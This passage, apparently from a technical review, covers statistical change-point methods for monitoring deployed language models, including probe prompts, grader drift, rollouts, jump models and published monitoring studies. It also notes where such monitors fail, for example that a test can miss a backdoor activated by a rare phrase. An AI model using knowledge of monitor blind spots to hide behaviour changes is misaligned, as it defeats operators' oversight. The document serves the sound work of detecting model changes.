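Romano and colleagues also replaced the random walk with a smooth wave, which is closer to a daily cycle. DeCAFS was more reliable than AR1Seg when there were real changes, but both became less accurate as the wave got faster. On series with a slow wave and no changes, DeCAFS fitted the wave as pure autocorrelation in about half the runs, and raised more false alarms as a result. This is a good reason to subtract a known cycle first rather than rely on the noise model to account for it.

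### A real shift can look like autocorrelation

All these corrections need an estimate of the dependence, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note that most change-point methods need a good one. But the change the operator is looking for can distort the estimate.

A shift in the mean can make independent scores look autocorrelated. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the mean shifts by 2 standard deviations halfway through the record. Most scores in the first half are then below the overall average and most in the second half are above it, so neighbouring scores tend to be on the same side. Their covariance is 1 and the overall variance is 2, which gives an apparent autocorrelation of 0.5. An operator who fits an AR(1) model to this record would estimate a long-run variance of 2 × 3 = 6, when the true value is 1. The corrected penalty would be six times as large as it should be, and the detector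 might miss the shift.

The autocorrelation in this example doesn't fade as the gap between hours grows, which is a warning sign. But strong autocorrelation fades slowly, so in a short record it can be hard to distinguish from autocorrelation that doesn't fade.

One remedy is to estimate the dependence after allowing each segment its own average, as the filtering procedure above does. DeCAFS instead uses differences between scores that are k hours apart. A single shift affects only k of these differences, and DeCAFS measures their spread with a median, which a few unusual values barely change. How the variance of the differences changes with k indicates the kind of noise. If the scores have variance 1 and the noise is independent, the variance of the differences is 2 for every k. For AR(1) noise with φ = 0.5, the variance is 1 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 2 and 1.75 for k = 3, and it levels off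 at 2. With a random walk, the variance keeps rising as k increases.

A level that drifts a lot produces data much like those from a constant level with highly autocorrelated noise. Romano and colleagues found that confusing the two had little effect on which changes DeCAFS detected, but could cause larger errors in the estimated level. An operator who wants to know how bad a fault is, and not only when it began, should treat the estimated level with caution. Records with many shifts are even harder to analyse, because the shifts affect a large share of the differences between observations.

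### Calibrating on blocks of real data

The formulas depend on a model of the noise, which may be wrong. Resampling lets the operator set λ without choosing one. Chatterjee and Qiu, in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits*, resample data from a period without changes to set CUSUM's limits when the distribution is unknown. Drawing single hours would destroy any dependence between them, so an operator with correlated scores should draw whole blocks:

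1. Take a long stretch of normal scores and cut it into blocks of one week.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial record.
3. Run the complete detector on it, including any cycle correction, and note the time of the first alarm.
4. Repeat this many times, and adjust λ until the average time matches the false-alarm budget.

Weekly blocks preserve the daily and weekly cycles as well as the correlation between neighbouring hours. Shorter blocks give more variety but break the dependence at more joins. One-day blocks would be long enough for AR(1) noise with φ = 0.5, whose correlation is negligible after a day, but they would break the weekly cycle, for example by putting a Sunday next to a Wednesday.

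A year of logs contains only 52 weekly blocks. Resampling can rearrange them but can't produce a week more unusual than any in the log, so the results are unreliable when the target is one false alarm in many years. If the "normal" data contain an unrecorded fault, resampling also copies it into many of the artificial records, which makes λ too high.

### Permutation tests fail too

Sliding-window tests have these problems too, even though they don't model the noise. An ordinary permutation test assumes that the hours are exchangeable, which Xie considers hard to justify for deployed language models. Shuffling the hours removes their autocorrelation, so the test compares the real difference between two blocks with shuffled differences that vary much less. With φ = 0.5, a test at the 5% level comparing the means of two adjacent 50-hour blocks gives a false alarm about 25% of the time.

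The operator can shuffle whole days instead of hours if the days are exchangeable. But with three days on each side, the p-value can't be below 10%, however many replies each day has.

Dependence therefore doesn't by itself favour either penalties or windows. Both need a higher threshold and become slower. With φ = 0.5 and thresholds raised to restore an average run length of about 7,000 hours, CUSUM and a 50-hour moving sum each take about 38 hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation, up from 14 and 22 hours respectively with independent scores. CUSUM is no longer faster in this case because the shift is now small relative to the long-run noise, and a 50-hour window happens to suit a shift of that size.

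## What goes wrong when the process is not stationary

A higher threshold can compensate for correlated scores, but not for behaviour that none of the monitor's states describes. Jump models in finance rely on a few states that recur with similar characteristics. Shu and colleagues refit the centres of their two states only every six months to keep them stable, so each refit replaces about 4% of a 12-year record. The states in share prices seem stable enough for this. In the hidden Markov model they fitted for comparison, the turbulent state was at least twice as volatile as the calm one in every window from 1982 to 2023.

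A deployed language model has no such history. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, about one every ten weeks, and each could have introduced behaviour that no earlier version had shown. Two days after a release, an operator who scores the model every hour has 48 observations of the new behaviour.

### New behaviour under an old label

Suppose a two-state jump model has centres at 0 and 2 standard deviations. The second centre comes from three months when a stricter system prompt raised refusals. An update then moves the score to 5 standard deviations, a refusal rate of about 7.1%. The jump model has only two states, so it assigns the new hours to the high one, and the operator looks for a change to the system prompt when the update was the cause.

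A fall in the score would be worse. If the update moves the score to −3, a refusal rate of about 2.1%, the deployed model may have started to answer dangerous requests. But the jump model assigns the data to the normal state, and each new hour adds to the evidence for that state.

Refitting with two states barely helps. For example, a year of hourly scores might have three months at 2 (the high state), three days at 5 and the rest at 0 (the normal state). Grouping the three days with the high state adds 627 to the squared error, while grouping the normal and high states together adds about 6,550. The best two-state fit therefore keeps the normal and high states and only moves the centre of the high state from 2 to 2.1. A third state would remove the added error of 627, but the operator has to know that one is needed.

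An alarm on poor fit can supply that information. Bemporad and colleagues distinguish finding when the state changes from finding when the jump model fits a data point badly. In both examples above, the score is 3 standard deviations from the nearest centre, so its squared distance averages 10 instead of the usual 1. An operator could run FOCuS on the difference between each score and the centre of its assigned state. With a threshold of 8, FOCuS would detect either update in about two hours.

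New behaviour at a level halfway between two centres is harder to detect, because the difference between an observation and its assigned centre changes sign whenever the label changes. The average squared distance still rises from 1 to about 2, and a 24-hour average would usually show this rise.

After such an alarm, the operator can add a state and estimate its centre from two days of independent hourly scores. The standard error is 0.14, which is precise enough for most purposes, but two days of scores aren't enough to tell whether the state has a weekly cycle or will recur.

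Penalised segmentation avoids the problem. The operator can still compare each segment's level with a list of known states and call it new if it matches none. For a model that changes every few weeks, segmentation seems a better default than a jump model, because a wrong label can delay the response to a fault.

### Has the model changed, or its users?

A new level may come from a change in the mix of requests, with no change in the model. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of sensitive ones, such as questions about drugs or weapons. If 10% of requests are sensitive, the overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the sensitive share doubles to 20% and the model stays the same, the rate rises to 5.6%, a shift of three standard deviations of the hourly rate.

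*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in an average into two parts. For refusals, the split is

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ new share × (new rate − old rate),

where each sum runs over the types of request. The first part is the effect of traffic and the second is the effect of the model. A frozen model can experience the first, while an update to the deployment creates the second, as *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) points out.

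Changes in traffic and changes in the model can hide each other. If the model's refusal rate on sensitive requests falls from 20% to 15% while their share of traffic doubles, the traffic change adds 1.8 percentage points to the overall refusal rate and the model change subtracts 1.0. The operator sees the overall rate rise from 3.8% to 4.6%, although the model has become more permissive. If the rate on sensitive requests instead falls to 11%, the overall rate stays at 3.8% and an alarm based on it will not sound.

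How to respond to a shift depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a change in the population may call for retraining or recalibration, but if a broken data pipeline causes the same observed shift, the pipeline needs to be repaired.

The operator can remove the effect of traffic by reweighting the score, which means calculating a refusal rate for each type of request and combining the rates with fixed weights, here 90% and 10%. Doubling the sensitive share then leaves the score at 3.8%. The noise is 0.53 percentage points, slightly lower than in the raw rate. But if the sensitive share falls to 1%, a tenth of the weight depends on only ten replies an hour, and the noise rises to 1.3 points.

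Reweighting corrects only for differences that the request types capture. If sensitive requests shift from medicines to explosives, refusals within that type will rise, and so will the reweighted score. An update to the classifier that assigns the types can have the same effect.

Probe prompts avoid both problems because the inputs never change. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) first collects reference answers from the service, then sends later queries to check for changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and edits to the system prompt.

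The following table shows how the three scores respond to different events:

| Event | Raw refusal rate | Reweighted rate | Probe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive requests | rises | flat | flat |
| Harsher requests within the sensitive type | rises | rises | flat |
| Model refuses more sensitive requests | rises | rises | rise, if they include such requests |
| Model refuses fewer, while users send more | may be flat | falls | fall, if they include such requests |
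| Refusals rise only in long sessions | rises | rises | flat, if probes are short |

Probes cover only what their author thought to include, and the set becomes less typical of real traffic as users change. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of prompts and on a fresh set drawn from shifted traffic. It also proposes measuring the share of prompts whose outcome changes between versions. If the old model refuses four of 100 probes and the new one refuses four others, the refusal rate stays at 4% but the outcome changes for 8% of prompts. This measure would miss an answer that becomes false or flattering, because it would still count as an answer. It also needs repeated runs, since a prompt that the model refuses half the time will often change outcome by chance.

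Even with good weights, an average can hide a fault in one part of the traffic. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild fall in quality in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked topics separately did.

### Rollouts that mix two versions

During a gradual rollout, the old and new versions both answer requests. Suppose the old version refuses 4% of requests and the new one refuses 6%, and the operator moves another tenth of the traffic to the new version each day. The overall refusal rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points a day for ten days, even though neither version changes.

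If the operator assigns each request at random, a 90:10 mix of the two versions gives the same distribution of refusal counts as a single model that refuses 4.2% of requests, so the refusal rate can't reveal the mixture. Answer lengths might, because their distribution would have two peaks if the two versions had different typical lengths.

An operator who logs the version with each reply can compare the two versions directly. In the first 24 hours, when the new version answers 100 requests an hour, the difference between the versions reaches about 4 standard errors, while the rise in the overall rate reaches only 1.6. The direct comparison also cancels daily cycles and changes in traffic, because both versions run at the same time. However, it requires random assignment. If the new version goes first to employees or paying customers, the difference between versions will include the difference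 between those users and everyone else.

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. This should limit the damage from a bad update, but it makes detection harder for outside customers, who can't see which version answered. A provider may also keep each account on one version. In that case, if a tenth of accounts are on the new version, a customer who probes from one account has a 90% chance of missing the change. With 20 accounts, the chance that at least one is on the new version is 88%.

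### Slow drift cut into steps

A rollout at least ends. Some scores keep drifting, and a method that fits constant levels will describe the drift as a series of steps. Consider again the refusal rate that climbs steadily from 4% to 5% over a hundred days. Without noise, dividing a ramp of L hours and total height R into m equal segments leaves a squared error of about

LR²/(12m²).

Adding segments reduces this error but increases the penalty. With β = 2 log n, the total is lowest with four segments, which puts false change-points on days 25, 50 and 75. Each step is about 0.4 standard deviations. An operator might search the deployment log around those dates and find an unrelated update near one of them.

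If the estimated change dates move as the record grows, the metric may be drifting gradually rather than changing in steps. For this ramp, the best fit on day 60 has steps on days 20 and 40, but by day 75 they have moved to days 25 and 50. The estimated date of a real step of reasonable size stays close to the true date. Another check is to fit a straight line to the same stretch, which describes this ramp perfectly without any change-points.

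### When the grader changes

Updating a grading model can shift the score substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In all five pairs, the two versions differed in how harshly they graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

The average isn't the only thing that can move. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

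- The whole scale moves but the order of the proposals stays the same, so the operator can recalibrate.
- Some proposals change places, so the operator has to score the old material again.
- The grader stops distinguishing between proposals, so the operator shouldn't use it.

Qwen 3.6 was mainly a case of the first kind and graded about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 was a case of the last kind, giving 93% of proposals the same score even though it wrote a specific justification for each. A monitor using such a grader would show very little noise because the score would hardly respond to the quality of the replies, so a sudden fall in the noise should also trigger an alarm.

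The standard remedy is to have the current grader rescore a fixed set of replies, called anchors, at regular intervals. The deployed model can't affect these replies, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. Zhang and Yang's check takes about 200 calls to the grader. Sunkavalli found that comparing new and earlier scores for 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

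Li adds human ratings to the anchors and runs two detectors, one on the live score and one on the gap between the grader and the humans. If the gap detector raises an alarm first, or within a set interval after the live-score detector, the method attributes the change to the grader. It detected a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, detected the same change in only 8% of runs when set to a similar false-alarm budget.

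If the grader and the monitored system change at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader and can miss a real fault. It also attributes a grader change to the system if the operator doesn't score anchors often enough for the anchor detector to raise an alarm in time. When a stricter grading prompt lowered the live scores, the rule identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

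Anchors can't catch every problem with a grader. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged grader can agree less with human judgement when it grades new kinds of cases. Only fresh human ratings of recent replies would reveal this. Keeping the grader on the same version helps, but only while the provider offers that version. One of Sunkavalli's 12 graders became unavailable partway through the study.

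### Users who adapt to the model

A model change can also change the traffic, because people change how they write when the model changes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target.

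To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote once they saw what the newer model could do. Probe prompts written for the old model would have measured only the first half, and reweighting might have treated the second as an unrelated change in traffic.

If users adapt to a change in the model, a single change could appear in the data as a step followed by a slow drift. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate from 4% to 6%, and over the next month users learn to rephrase their requests until the rate settles at 5%. The fault appears to be half repaired, but the model is as strict as it was just after the update, and users are doing extra work. Replaying a sample of prompts from before the update on the new model would show that it is no less strict. Replay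 is harder for long conversations, because each message depends on the reply before it.

### When load decides the state

Adaptation also breaks assumption A1, that the sequence of states is independent of the inputs. A provider that serves a lighter model at peak load would break it more directly, because the number of requests would determine the state.

Some systems adjust to load. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller in Microsoft's Bing search engine that switches the product to one of several tested, reduced versions when traffic surges, which happens about twice a week. *MorphServe* (2025) describes a research system that replaces parts of a language model with quantised versions as load rises. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its limits may also shorten the context or switch off a verifier. Not every provider does this, and Anthropic says it never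 intentionally degrades its models.

Suppose the main model and off-peak traffic are as in the earlier refusal example, with an overall refusal rate of 3.8%. At peak, the share of sensitive requests doubles and the provider switches to a lighter model that refuses 3% of ordinary requests and 25% of sensitive ones, so the overall rate is 7.4%. Half of the 3.6-point rise comes from the change in users' requests and half from the lighter model, but a jump model fitted to the overall rate has only two states, centred at 3.8% and 7.4%. If the provider then stops using the lighter model, the peak rate falls to 5.6%, which is exactly halfway between the two centres, so neither state fits better than the other.

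A jump model can still be fitted, since a deterministic rule can generate its states, as Bemporad and colleagues note. But the penalty λ no longer corresponds to one switching probability, because a switch to the lighter model is far more likely at six in the evening than at four in the morning. An operator who knows the load could lower λ at busy times. Sending the same probes at peak and off-peak hours would separate the effect of the lighter model from that of the change in requests.

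The probe account has to resemble a real user, though. According to OpenAI, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which their chats switched to a mini version of the model. An account that sent ten probes an hour would never have reached that limit, so it would have missed the switch.

### Using a known release date

Most of the difficulty in detecting a change comes from not knowing when it might have happened. For a year of hourly scores, the standard penalty of 18.2 corresponds to a difference of 4.3 standard errors. If the operator knows the release date and plans a single comparison in advance, a test at the 1% level requires a difference of only 2.6 standard errors.

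When the record before the shift is long, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 7 hours on average to reach that reduced threshold, instead of 18. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 7 days instead of 19.

The operator has to choose the score and the length of the comparison before the release. Repeating the test every hour turns the comparison back into a search for a change. When Li repeated a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of records with no change. In records with a change, 16 of its 60 detections came too early.

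A release may also attract curious users on the same day, so the comparison should use probes or reweighted scores. It should also focus on the requests that the release could affect. Knowing the date of the idle-session bug in Claude Code, for example, would have done little to help an operator who compared all traffic.

### Baselines that move

After an approved release, the operator can measure a new baseline. Agents that learn while in use have no clear date for doing so. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that answered questions from memory and learned by asking one another. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never updated their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, so the group had to keep changing to stay accurate.

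The monitor reduces all the agents' answers to one score per round and raises an alarm when the score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the baseline average. When the baseline was fixed on rounds 100 to 300, the monitor repeatedly raised alarms in response to ordinary learning. The score stayed mostly within the limits when the baseline instead covered the latest 200 rounds.

Like a moving reference block, the moving baseline can miss slow drift and eventually absorbs a lasting shift. With a 200-hour window and limits at three standard deviations, a lasting shift of one standard deviation causes only about one alarm on average before the baseline adjusts to the new level. CUSUM also absorbs the shift if it estimates the normal level from a moving window, although it can accumulate some evidence while the window fills with data from after the shift.

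Chauvin and colleagues used a moving baseline of 100 samples to track live services. That suits their aim of finding when sudden changes happened, but it would be a poor way to check whether a service still matches the version a customer approved.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift. They have proved this only for the moving baseline, and the proof requires, among other things, independent scores from a stable distribution. They acknowledge that their own simulation does not meet the proof's conditions. The dilemma is milder for a hosted model whose weights stay fixed between releases, because there is little legitimate reason for its probe scores to drift. The operator can therefore keep one baseline from each approved release until the next. For agents with memories, it makes sense to run a fixed and a moving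 baseline together, and to have a person review what the agents have learned before resetting the fixed one.

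## What monitoring of live language models has found

The first studies of change in deployed models compared two dates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were openly different versions. It also describes a more worrying result from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single API model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two tests can show that a model changed between them, but not when or how many times.

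Finding out when a model changed requires repeated tests, which are expensive with conventional benchmarks. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Most later monitors therefore use very short probe prompts.

### One token per test

The log-probability method repeatedly sends the letter "x" and needs only one token of output per request. Services return log probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a token may appear in some replies but not others. The method fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the true value can't be higher. A permutation test then compares the averages from the two periods.

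One token can be enough because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter all of a model's weights, which shifts its answers even to unrelated prompts. The choice of prompt hardly mattered. The longest of 16 prompts, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than the prompt "x".

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built the TinyChange benchmark from five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each, 290 in all. Some copies had between 1 and 512 steps of extra training on ordinary conversations. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed. Each test compared ten replies per prompt from the original with ten from the copy.

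The results use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test finds a larger difference between the original model and an altered copy than between the original and itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Tokens sent and received per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 28 and 20 |
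| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | 210,000 and 9,900 |
| MMD on 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | 29,000 and 20,000 |

The first two intervals overlap substantially, so the saving in tokens is better established than the lead in accuracy. Results also varied widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. The log-probability test reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers deleted about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions required deleting one in 16 and the MMD test required deleting half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. In the smallest Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

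An AUC of 0.915 averages the test's performance over every possible threshold, including many that would raise false alarms several times a day, so an operator can't tell from it how well the test would work as an hourly alarm.

### 37 suspected changes without an answer key

Chauvin and colleagues also watched 189 live endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, every hour for more than four months. The ten providers' records add up to 42.8 years. The alarm rule had three steps:

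1. Each hour, compute the difference between the latest 24 samples and the 24 before them.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of this statistic over a running window of 100 samples.
3. Report a change if the statistic is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

A difference of 1.0 in log probability means that a token has become more or less likely by a factor of 2.7. The first condition therefore ignores small shifts, and the second guards against false alarms from endpoints whose log probabilities fluctuate a lot. Some strictness was necessary because the record contains about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test at the 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything.

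The strict rule is also slow and much less sensitive than the benchmark test. After a change, the statistic rises over 24 hours as the newer window fills with post-change data. Without noise, a shift of 2 takes 12 hours to bring the statistic to 1.0, and a shift of 0.9 never does. Anyone reusing the rule should exclude the latest day from the running window. Otherwise the rising statistic would inflate its own baseline, and even without noise its distance from that baseline would drop below 12 standard deviations by the fourth hour.

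The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can keep a fixed copy of the weights. The rule flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 years of combined records. At the average rate one would expect six, and if changes were independent, chance would produce none only about 0.3% of the time. OpenAI's endpoints may be more stable, but noisier log probabilities would also make it harder for a change to reach 12 standard deviations.

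The largest weakness is that nobody knows how many of the 37 changes were real or how many others the rule missed. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A real change may still be harmless. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. The method can't distinguish this kind of change from a new model or a new system prompt.

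Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement but have not published a comparison.

### When a service returns only text

Most services don't return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely next token. For most prompts, one token is clearly ahead, and a small change to the weights doesn't affect the output. When two tokens are tied, tiny differences in the arithmetic determine which one is chosen, so the output varies between requests. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time. The paper calls these prompts border inputs and proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, they become extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while other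 prompts become useless for detecting them.

Border inputs are easy to find. Trying 1,000 short prompts three times each produced at least one on 73% of 131 endpoints. The monitor stores 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later collects three new replies to each. It then measures the distance between the old and new token frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1. If two tokens each made up half of the stored replies and one of them appears in all three new replies, the distance is 0.5.

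An unchanged model would also give three identical replies to such a prompt a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence. It would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 for $67.

In the live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. There is independent confirmation for one of them in Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The four-day condition makes false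 alarms unlikely, but it would have missed the Grok fault of July 2025, which lasted 16 hours.

A change can also destroy the ties, so the operator may then have to search for new border inputs. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this search in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by using the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, collects 800 short replies at a time and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sums the energy distances between these replies and a baseline set across all prompts, then uses a permutation test to obtain a p-value.

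The system then combines the p-values from successive rounds using e-values. An e-value measures evidence of a change and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so a large one is rare without a change. Once the combined evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the newest replies the baseline.

In controlled tests, the method detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantisation in the next round. It took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. No single round gave enough evidence of that change, but the combined evidence was enough. Leshin and colleagues don't report a long-run false-alarm rate. This matters because every round uses the same baseline, and an unusual baseline would make all later rounds look different.

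The monitoring also covered several providers of the open-weight model Kimi K2. In November 2025 the system detected no changes on the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, but detected one in nearly every round on DeepInfra's endpoint. In December it flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but the paper gives no evidence that the answers became better or worse.

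A jump model might help with a record like DeepInfra's. If requests moved among a few server configurations, the endpoint would keep returning to the same few states. A monitor that replaces its baseline after every alarm would report each return as a new change.

### Ignoring changes that are too small to matter

Given enough data, a test for any difference will detect differences that no user would notice. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable but that providers should disclose them so that users can check their own applications. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that lets the auditor decide how large a change must be to count.

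Their test works like a series of bets. An automatic scorer rates the replies of the original and the current model to the same prompt, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, looks for a pattern that separates the two sets of scores. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which each prompt multiplies by

(1 + φ(original's score) − φ(current model's score)) / e^ε.

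If the two score distributions differ by no more than the tolerance ε, wealth can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as wealth reaches 20.

The tolerance ε applies to every prompt, whereas a jump penalty applies once per switch, so a difference smaller than ε never accumulates into an alarm, however long it lasts. In penalised segmentation, even a tiny shift justifies a change-point if the regimes on both sides are long enough. To ignore tiny shifts permanently, an operator needs a tolerance as well as a penalty.

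Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training. Even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, almost 80% of tests detected the change within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

To choose a tolerance above zero, they measured how far the toxicity scores moved when only the sampling settings changed, which gave an ε of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, and all five had become more toxic on average. In a translation experiment, they based the tolerance on the effect of adding examples to the prompt. The test then detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples.

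These scores are closer to what users care about than the probability of one token is, but the experiments compared models that the researchers ran themselves. The test can also miss a narrow change, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates. It is better suited to an audit than to continuous monitoring, because after 1,000 prompts with no change, a tolerance of 0.0038 alone would divide the bettor's wealth by about 45, and the bettor would have to recover that loss before the test could detect a later change. CUSUM avoids this problem by restarting at zero.

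### What live traffic adds

Zhou and colleagues adapt betting to continuous monitoring by starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every observation. The total wealth M follows

new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + b × r),

where b is the share of wealth staked and r is the return on the latest bet. To calculate r, the method scores the new observation and subtracts the average score of a calibration set from before monitoring began. An alarm at a total of 1,000 gives an average run length of at least 1,000 observations when the calibration set is large, and in their experiments 30 examples were enough. The total plays the same role as e^λ in the two-state jump model.

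The betting strategy can change what it looks for as data arrive. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the text, and the monitor bets on those whose answers seem to be changing. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version detected the change faster than the other practical monitors. It was also faster than a fixed monitor that already had a description of the change, because that description matched the real reviews poorly.

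The researchers also tested the method on clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI tool drafts notes and clinicians edit them. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones. Answers to the yes-or-no questions showed that clinicians had become less likely to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary content, and many rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes. This is the best evidence so far that a monitor can detect a change that matters to users, although the change was an improvement.

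The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect. The theory assumes independent observations, and the researchers built their data streams by drawing notes from the two periods. In a hospital, one clinician may edit many notes in a row in the same style, so consecutive observations may not be independent.

Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, analysed a week of requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, in their original order. They tracked the average number of tokens in replies to coding requests every five minutes and modelled a daily cycle. Their Bayesian method uses prior probabilities for the time and size of a change instead of a fixed penalty. They used the first day, a Friday, to set the alarm threshold.

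The method found changes on Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings, with delays of 35 minutes, 23 hours and 1 hour 40 minutes. It found no more before the record ended on Thursday. Yang and colleagues note that there are no labels to check these dates against, but that the changes match visible shifts in the data. The dates suggest an ordinary weekend. People write less code on Saturdays, and a model fitted to one Friday doesn't account for that, even with a daily cycle. Such a change matters for planning server capacity, but it is not evidence that the language model behaved differently.

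### Penalties remain untested

None of these studies uses a penalty per change:

| Study | How it decides to raise an alarm | What it observes | Do the detected changes matter to users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | Two adjacent fixed windows | Probe prompts | Unknown |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Fixed reference, plus four days of persistence | Probe prompts | Yes in one confirmed case |
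| Leshin and colleagues | Sequential rule | Probe prompts | Unknown |
| Richter and colleagues | Sequential rule with a tolerance | Test prompts | Yes, if the scorer is good |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sequential rule | Live traffic | Yes, according to clinicians |
| Yang and colleagues | Sequential Bayesian rule | Live traffic | Mainly through server load |

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a statistical jump model to the outputs of a deployed language model or used penalised segmentation to monitor one. A few come close. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses PELT or binary segmentation on test scores from successive stages of training. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) applies PELT with the standard penalty to the accuracy of AI agents' memories across checkpoints, but neither paper follows a service in use.

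The study closest to this kind of monitoring is *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026), which covers two months of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One series measured how similar the posts in each sample were to one another, at intervals of about six hours. PELT found 12 change-points in this series at the chosen penalty. Dividing the penalty by √3 gave 22, and multiplying it by √3 gave 5.

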